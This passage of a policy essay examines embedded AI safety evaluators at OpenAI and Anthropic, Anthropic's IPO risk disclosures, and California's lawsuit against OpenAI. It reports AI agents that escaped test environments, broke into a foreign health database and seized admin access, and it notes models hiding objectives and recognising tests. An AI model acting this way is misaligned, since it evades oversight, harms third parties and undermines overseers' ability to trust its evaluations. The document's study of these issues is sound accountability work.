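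METR has more freedom within a narrower area. It can decide what to look for in the training run that OpenAI has selected, so it could find a problem that neither side had thought to list. But it can't look for that problem in a different run unless OpenAI agrees. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR had proposed in October. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, which would test whether OpenAI's monitors detect bad behaviour.

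Transluce's agreement with OpenAI runs for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the organization can ask for more access during the assessment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI provides computing power, equipment and a workspace. The two intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027. Infobae reports that this assessment will examine how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

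Goodfire's role is different because it will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, largely by helping them train models better, though it will publish some findings. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, this sounds like supplementation, which may well make models safer but does little to confirm OpenAI's claims. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is somewhat reassuring, but it is still awkward for an assessor to have a client that might buy it.

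### What the public will be able to read

The publication rules are better than the ones evaluators accepted a few months earlier. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR and Redwood Research then each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report. A broad summary became public in October, but the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from it (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

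That review also shows how quickly such findings become outdated. The researchers found several flaws, but they had assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. When the summary came out in October, OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its live safeguards. METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes, so readers had only OpenAI's word that the system had improved.

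Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Readers may therefore learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to judge how strong the evidence is. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report and can likewise reveal whether OpenAI's restrictions had a meaningful effect. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access or redactions.

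However, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious restriction because models can do harm before release, which was the main reason for putting evaluators inside companies. If Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its testers, OpenAI and the committee will know, but customers and investors won't. They could easily assume that a favourable public report on the released models covers everything Transluce saw.

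### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off during part of a training run, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish what it finds. If the records are missing or outside the agreed scope, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions.

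The rule has some advantages. An employee may have misremembered or passed on a rumour, and a formal statement makes the company responsible for the information. If the statement were false and concerned catastrophic risk, California could try to fine OpenAI under SB 53. But the rule also introduces self-certification into a report that readers will assume is third-party. The company can block the information an evaluator most needs from employees, which is what they know but never wrote down.

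Publishing refusals solves this problem if OpenAI refuses only when the truth is embarrassing, since readers can then work out what a refusal means. Suppose Apollo asks OpenAI for 100 attestations, 10 of which would confirm something embarrassing. If OpenAI refuses only those 10, every refusal conceals something embarrassing. If it also refuses 30 harmless ones to protect its secrets, only 10 of the 40 refusals (25%) do. Readers therefore learn less from refusals when a company can cite confidentiality more freely.

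OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. The assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. An employee with a serious concern may not want OpenAI to know about it, especially after the company's recent firings. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in October that those firings show the danger of letting AI companies police themselves (Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

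### How the terms compare with the promises

These agreements don't provide the employee-like access Altman promised. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who points out that none of the assessors can read employees' conversations on OpenAI's internal Slack. Only two of the four seem to be allowed to interview staff. She says interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots".

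The agreements meet some of the Forum's conditions better than others. OpenAI has brought in four organisations with different skills, as the Forum wanted, and Transluce can speak directly to the board's committee. But the Forum would allow redactions only for a short list of reasons, while OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove "intellectual property and other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Transluce's published terms contain no protection against a retaliatory lawsuit.

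OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since AI companies worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals, but OpenAI could also use it to keep out a tough critic. Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say on so much of what it covers. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the assessors themselves published most of the terms the magazine criticises.

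OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list. The Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, though standards are still immature. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House accord, which promises much less than Altman did. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge and takes this as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from it. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily.

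Evaluators' weak bargaining position may explain why Transluce accepted less than the conditions its own leaders had just signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, recently agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before release, but got four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Six weeks inside OpenAI is generous by that standard, even with restrictions.

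### What Anthropic and other developers have arranged

Anthropic was the first company to name an embedded evaluator. In mid-September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff are to have employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR found that the two companies did not address this possible conflict of interest in their press releases.

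The arrangement's weakness is almost the opposite of OpenAI's. Accenture should be able to see more than Transluce can, but the Forum would not consider it independent if the other business is significant. Readers of a favourable report can't easily detect when an assessor has missed a problem because its access was limited, or understated one to keep a client.

METR has also been examining Anthropic. In November it published an assessment of how much AI speeds up the company's own research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes this as one of three subjects to assess, along with whether training might hide evidence of worse behaviour and whether a developer's agents could do serious harm undetected. METR admits that free computing power and work with unreleased models give it reasons to stay on good terms with AI companies. Its findings on Anthropic nevertheless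 led to calls for new regulation.

Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedded evaluators in September, according to the AI Evaluator Forum. Musk's SpaceXAI and Google signed the White House accord, but Microsoft is not on NPR's list of signatories. A promise to bring in an assessor doesn't help a customer much until the company says who will do the work, what they can see and whether they can publish a bad result.

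## 2026: how vetted users, investors and courts treat developers' safety statements

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and the next day it set a price range for its first public share offering. Customers and investors had to decide how far to trust what the company had published about safety. The same month, California asked a court to decide whether OpenAI's statements about its tests had misled the public.

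### Vetting the customer

Fable and Mythos are variants of one underlying model, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic offers Mythos to organisations it has vetted through verification programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and businesses can request access for a whole team.

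These programmes exist because the same skill can help both defenders and attackers. A filter that blocks requests to find holes in software hinders the people who repair them as well as the people who use them to break in. The developer can check who is asking, then relax the filter for some customers and keep it for everyone else.

Securities law gives accredited investors less protection because it presumes they can judge an investment or bear the loss. Vetting a model's customers resembles this sophistication test, but it helps the developer judge whether a customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for the model, and doesn't help the customer judge the model.

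A hospital's research group, for instance, might pass the vetting easily. Its biologists could spot a badly designed experiment, but they probably couldn't tell whether the model sometimes hides its mistakes, or whether the developer's tests would have caught this. A security firm is better placed because testing software is its job, but it can only see how the model behaves on the firm's own work.

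An approved customer may need better evidence than an ordinary one, because it gets a version with fewer restrictions. If Fable and Mythos differ mainly in their safeguards, a test of what the underlying model knows applies to both. But a test of how reliably Fable refuses dangerous requests provides very little evidence about Mythos. In the Ralston Purina case, the Supreme Court asked whether the buyers had access to the information they needed. A developer could meet that standard by giving approved customers the full test results for the version they will use and telling them when those results change.

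Approval also goes out of date. Suppose a developer approves a company with 500 employees who use the model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of losing their login details to a thief. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%.$$

The company could be just as trustworthy as it was when it applied. The developer therefore needs to monitor how customers use the model and check again when the project or the people change.

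Anthropic's share prospectus mentions strict guardrails and trusted access programmes designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But vetting users for such programmes doesn't remove the developer's legal duties. SB 53 generally treats a model as deployed once a third party can use it, even one the developer has vetted.

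### What private investors can ask for

Investors in a private funding round negotiate what they will see, and can insist on test results or contractual statements about testing. Anthropic announced a round in May 2026 that valued it at $965 billion. Outsiders usually can't tell whether investors in such a round asked for these assurances.

Founders can still face charges for lying to private investors. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, alleging that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when contract workers were completing them by hand. That kind of lie is fairly easy to expose because someone only has to find the workers. Poor safety testing may not be discovered until the system causes harm, if at all.

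Alongside Anthropic's public offering, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares privately at the public offering price. Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie* reports that these shares are not registered.

Some of the expert companies buying shares also profit from Anthropic's growth in other ways, so their purchases may be less reassuring to a small investor than they appear. Anthropic has committed to spending about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Google might therefore accept thinner evidence about safety than an investor who can gain only from the shares.

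Unregistered shares also carry weaker legal protection. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that an investor suing under section 11 must have bought shares registered under the misleading statement, so the private buyers can't use section 11 for these shares. Once unregistered shares trade alongside registered ones, people who buy on the stock market may struggle to prove which kind they own.

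### What Anthropic told the public

In a public offering, investors rely on a document that everyone can read instead of negotiating with the company. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and published the filing on 26 October. It made five confidential amendments in between, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. During such a review, SEC staff may ask a company to substantiate its business claims or say more about its risks. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy or adequacy.

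Anthropic amended the filing three times in November. The last version, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), is dated 17 November. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company priced its shares at $83 the next day, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and that the offering of 980 million shares raised $81.3 billion. Trading began on 19 November.

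Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its IPO for ordinary investors, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026). That is as many as 196 million shares, worth about $16 billion at the offering price. These investors didn't have to pass a test of wealth or knowledge to buy shares, so they depended heavily on the prospectus.

Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes. They mix factual claims about the present with warnings about what could happen. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes many of the most striking passages. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, describe a draft from September, whose wording may differ from the final version.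 The two kinds of statement are easier to compare side by side:

| Subject | Stated as fact | Given as a warning | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives | Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are | Nolan |
| Research | Models write a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and do more of its research, including safety research | Misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models | Nolan |
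| Release (September draft) | Continuous, overlapping releases are part of staying at the frontier | Anthropic may discover some abilities only after they have caused serious incidents | Wang and Soni |
| Safeguards | Anthropic has guardrails and trusted access programmes | Progress could outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models | Hindustan Times; Boston 25 News |

The factual claims are more informative than the warnings. In the September draft, Anthropic acknowledged that models may recognise tests, and that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". An investor could reasonably give Anthropic's good test results less weight for that reason. But the statement doesn't specify how large the limitation is for any particular model.

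Whether a safeguard exists is also a matter of fact, but its purpose isn't evidence that it works. A trusted access programme "designed to" block misuse might stop 99% of malicious applicants or only half of them.

A customer who read only Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 would probably have been more confident than an investor who read the risk factors in the prospectus. Rzeczpospolita reports that Anthropic said the models had gone through rigorous safety and alignment testing, and that it had developed new evaluation and monitoring tools before the launch. This is consistent with the prospectus, since tests can be rigorous by current standards and still miss a lot.

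Some warnings in the prospectus would also be useful to customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes one saying that Anthropic might have to withdraw or retrain a model if new abilities are discovered only after release. A hospital that relies on a model would want to plan for that, but it has little reason to read a prospectus written for investors.

### Why a warning can protect the company without informing the investor

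Suppose Anthropic's tests miss a dangerous ability, the model causes a disaster, and the share price collapses. Investors who sue might argue that the prospectus made the company's testing sound better than it was. Anthropic could reply that it had told them its tests might miss something.

American courts accept this kind of argument up to a point. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a specific warning can keep a forecast from being misleading. Congress added stronger protection for forecasts in 1995 but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic would have to rely on the courts' doctrine for its prospectus.

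A risk warning gives a company less protection if it describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed the data of people using its social network, Google+. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million to settle. An AI developer would run a similar risk if it warned that its models "could" break into other companies' systems without mentioning that they already had. Anthropic's filing seems to avoid this, since Hindustan Times reports that it cites recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of unintended results.

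A company can be held liable for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus but faces little legal penalty for exaggerating one, so it has good reason to warn about nearly everything. The State of AI is therefore partly right that Anthropic's filing differs from its earlier talk of existential risk. It argues that the earlier talk had few consequences for the company and helped its brand, while a prospectus carries legal liability. The warnings did not put investors off, and the shares rose by more than 34% on their first day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

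A warning that careful and careless developers would both publish shouldn't change anyone's opinion of a developer's testing. The length of the risk section isn't a good guide either. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used 38 of 277 pages for its risk section, roughly half Anthropic's share. The difference could mean that SpaceX has fewer AI risks, thinks less about them or has different lawyers.

Investors would find it more useful to know which version the company tested, when, by what method, what it found, and who checked the work. Wang and Soni report that the draft didn't include how much Anthropic spends on safety research. They add that Anthropic had separately put safety work at roughly 6% of its research computing, based on one sample week in July. That figure measures only the computing used, so it doesn't show how good the work was.

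Companies other than AI developers also make vague statements about AI risk. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports that over 7,000 companies had filed with the SEC. The share mentioning a risk from AI rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024. But many of the passages were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk, so the increase in disclosure did not necessarily make it easier to tell the companies apart.

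### Promises made on listing day

On the day trading began, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems". Hindustan Times quotes him as saying the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that the systems were safe and under human control, and wouldn't bend to business or political pressure.

The prospectus seems more guarded. Mowshowitz (2026) read the October version closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. This may be compatible with Amodei's promise, since delaying one unsafe model is different from slowing the company's overall pace. But an investor can't easily tell what the promise would require if a competitor were about to release something better.

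A general promise is also hard to enforce. Goldman Sachs's shareholders sued over its conduct in deals such as Abacus, claiming that statements like "our clients' interests always come first" had kept the share price too high. In 2021 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the statements were when deciding whether they had affected the price. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the shareholders couldn't sue as a class. Amodei's promise includes no test, deadline or level of confidence, so shareholders might have similar trouble enforcing it.

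Ordinary shareholders who lose confidence in Anthropic's tests can do little except sell. They can't force stricter testing by voting, because the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a trust chooses a majority of the board. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton professor David Hsu calls the possibility of capability outpacing safety "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences". The trust exists partly to deal with that issue, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, but Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together could overrule it.

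### Accounts expire, but safety results don't

Anthropic first amended its October prospectus within a week, on 2 November, and added a new risk. According to Rijo, Anthropic estimated that it might "imminently" meet its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, which would trigger extra safety rules.

The amendment also contained newer accounts. Under SEC rules, the June figures in the October version would generally have become stale on 13 November, about four and a half months after the date they described, according to National Law Review. The rule covers financial statements, not safety results, so a developer could include a safety result of the same age in its prospectus without rerunning the test, provided this didn't make the prospectus misleading.

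Safety results seem to need such a rule at least as much as accounts do. Revenue for June stays the same however much the company grows afterwards, but a test result from June may describe a model that customers can no longer use.

Now that it is listed, Anthropic must report every quarter and disclose material changes to its risk factors, which should bring some of its safety statements up to date. Between those reports, listed companies must announce certain events quickly. Since 2023, for instance, most have had to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. But that rule covers incidents that threaten the company's own systems or data, so it wouldn't obviously apply if a listed developer's agents attacked somebody else, as OpenAI's did in July.

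### Underwriters and insurers

Anthropic's 22 underwriters had more power than any small investor to demand evidence. As *BarChris* shows, accepting management's answers might not protect them from liability under section 11. They could have asked for the original records of important safety tests or hired an evaluator to review them. The public doesn't usually see this review, and its purpose is to check that the prospectus is accurate, so underwriters can still sell the shares if a developer discloses that its tests are weak.

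Insurers have a more lasting interest in how a system behaves, because they may have to pay if its performance declines. In 2025 a Canadian company, Armilla, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla first assesses the model to set a baseline for its performance. In an example the company gave, a policy might pay out if a chatbot that had given correct information 95% of the time fell to 85%.

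This works for errors that are frequent enough to count, but catastrophes are harder to insure. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that any single insurer, and possibly the whole industry, may be unable to cover one. An insurer could still require safety tests before selling a smaller policy.

### What California has to prove against OpenAI

Investors can sue over false statements only if they bought or sold the securities. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is a way for the state to act for everyone else. The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to keep them from escaping and doing damage. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

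In its complaint, the state alleges that agents harmed others besides Hugging Face: some got into a foreign government's database of health information, and others gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what counts as losing control. Eighty failures in 10,000 tests would be one in 125, while 80 in 10 million would be one in 125,000. Either rate might contradict a promise of constant oversight, but the two would suggest very different levels of care.

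The first claim is under California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To show that a practice was fraudulent, the state needs to prove that a statement was likely to deceive the public, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive, or that anybody relied on the statement or lost money. That is far less than an investor must prove under Rule 10b-5.

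The law allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and judges have a lot of discretion over both the number of violations they count and the amount they impose. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the maximum would be $200,000. If the court counted a misleading statement once for each of a million people who received it, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

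The second claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, which generally means a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. This claim is about OpenAI's conduct, so it could succeed even if all its statements were true. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". A court can order a defendant to remove a nuisance or pay for its removal.

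California courts have both accepted and rejected nuisance claims over dangerous products. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order that former lead paint manufacturers pay to clean up older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing the danger. In 2021 a trial judge rejected nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI's agents are alleged to have attacked other people's computers directly, which may be easier to connect to the company than harm from a product that customers bought and used. But OpenAI could argue that it has fixed its test environment and that there is no continuing nuisance to remove.

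The complaint's first page cites the unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because an unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of another law. The older laws help the state because they apply to companies of any size and aren't limited to SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk.

California wants a penalty for a past safety statement and court-ordered changes at OpenAI. The changes could matter more than the penalty if they required OpenAI to let outsiders check its test environments regularly, because those checks would help people judge new safety statements.

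OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same problem. That may be a fair objection to being singled out, but it doesn't answer the allegation that the company misled people about its own tests. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, the company wasn't knowingly hiding an attack in progress, but it also can't have been watching its agents very closely.

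The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI may have legitimate reasons to protect some of the records, and no court has ruled on the accusation. But if an Attorney General with subpoenas can't get a full list of incidents, an ordinary customer has little chance of checking a developer's statement before relying on it.

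Anthropic also faces a lawsuit. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has accused it and other developers of knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. In such a case, a risk warning that helps a company defend itself against a disappointed shareholder could also help an injured outsider argue that the company knew about the danger.

### The federal inquiry

Reuters reported on 30 September that a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. An inquiry is not an accusation, and the FTC may take no action. The FTC can sue over unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide, including false claims made to customers who never bought shares.

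The FTC also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim about its product before making the claim, a rule that suits safety claims well. A company that says tests prove something must have the tests.

In 2025 the FTC applied this approach to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the tool had been built mainly to assess academic writing, and independent tests on general text found it was right only 53% of the time. Workado agreed to stop making accuracy claims without reliable evidence. A developer that tests a model in a chat window and then advertises it as safe for running a company's computers would be making a similar mistake, with potentially much worse results.
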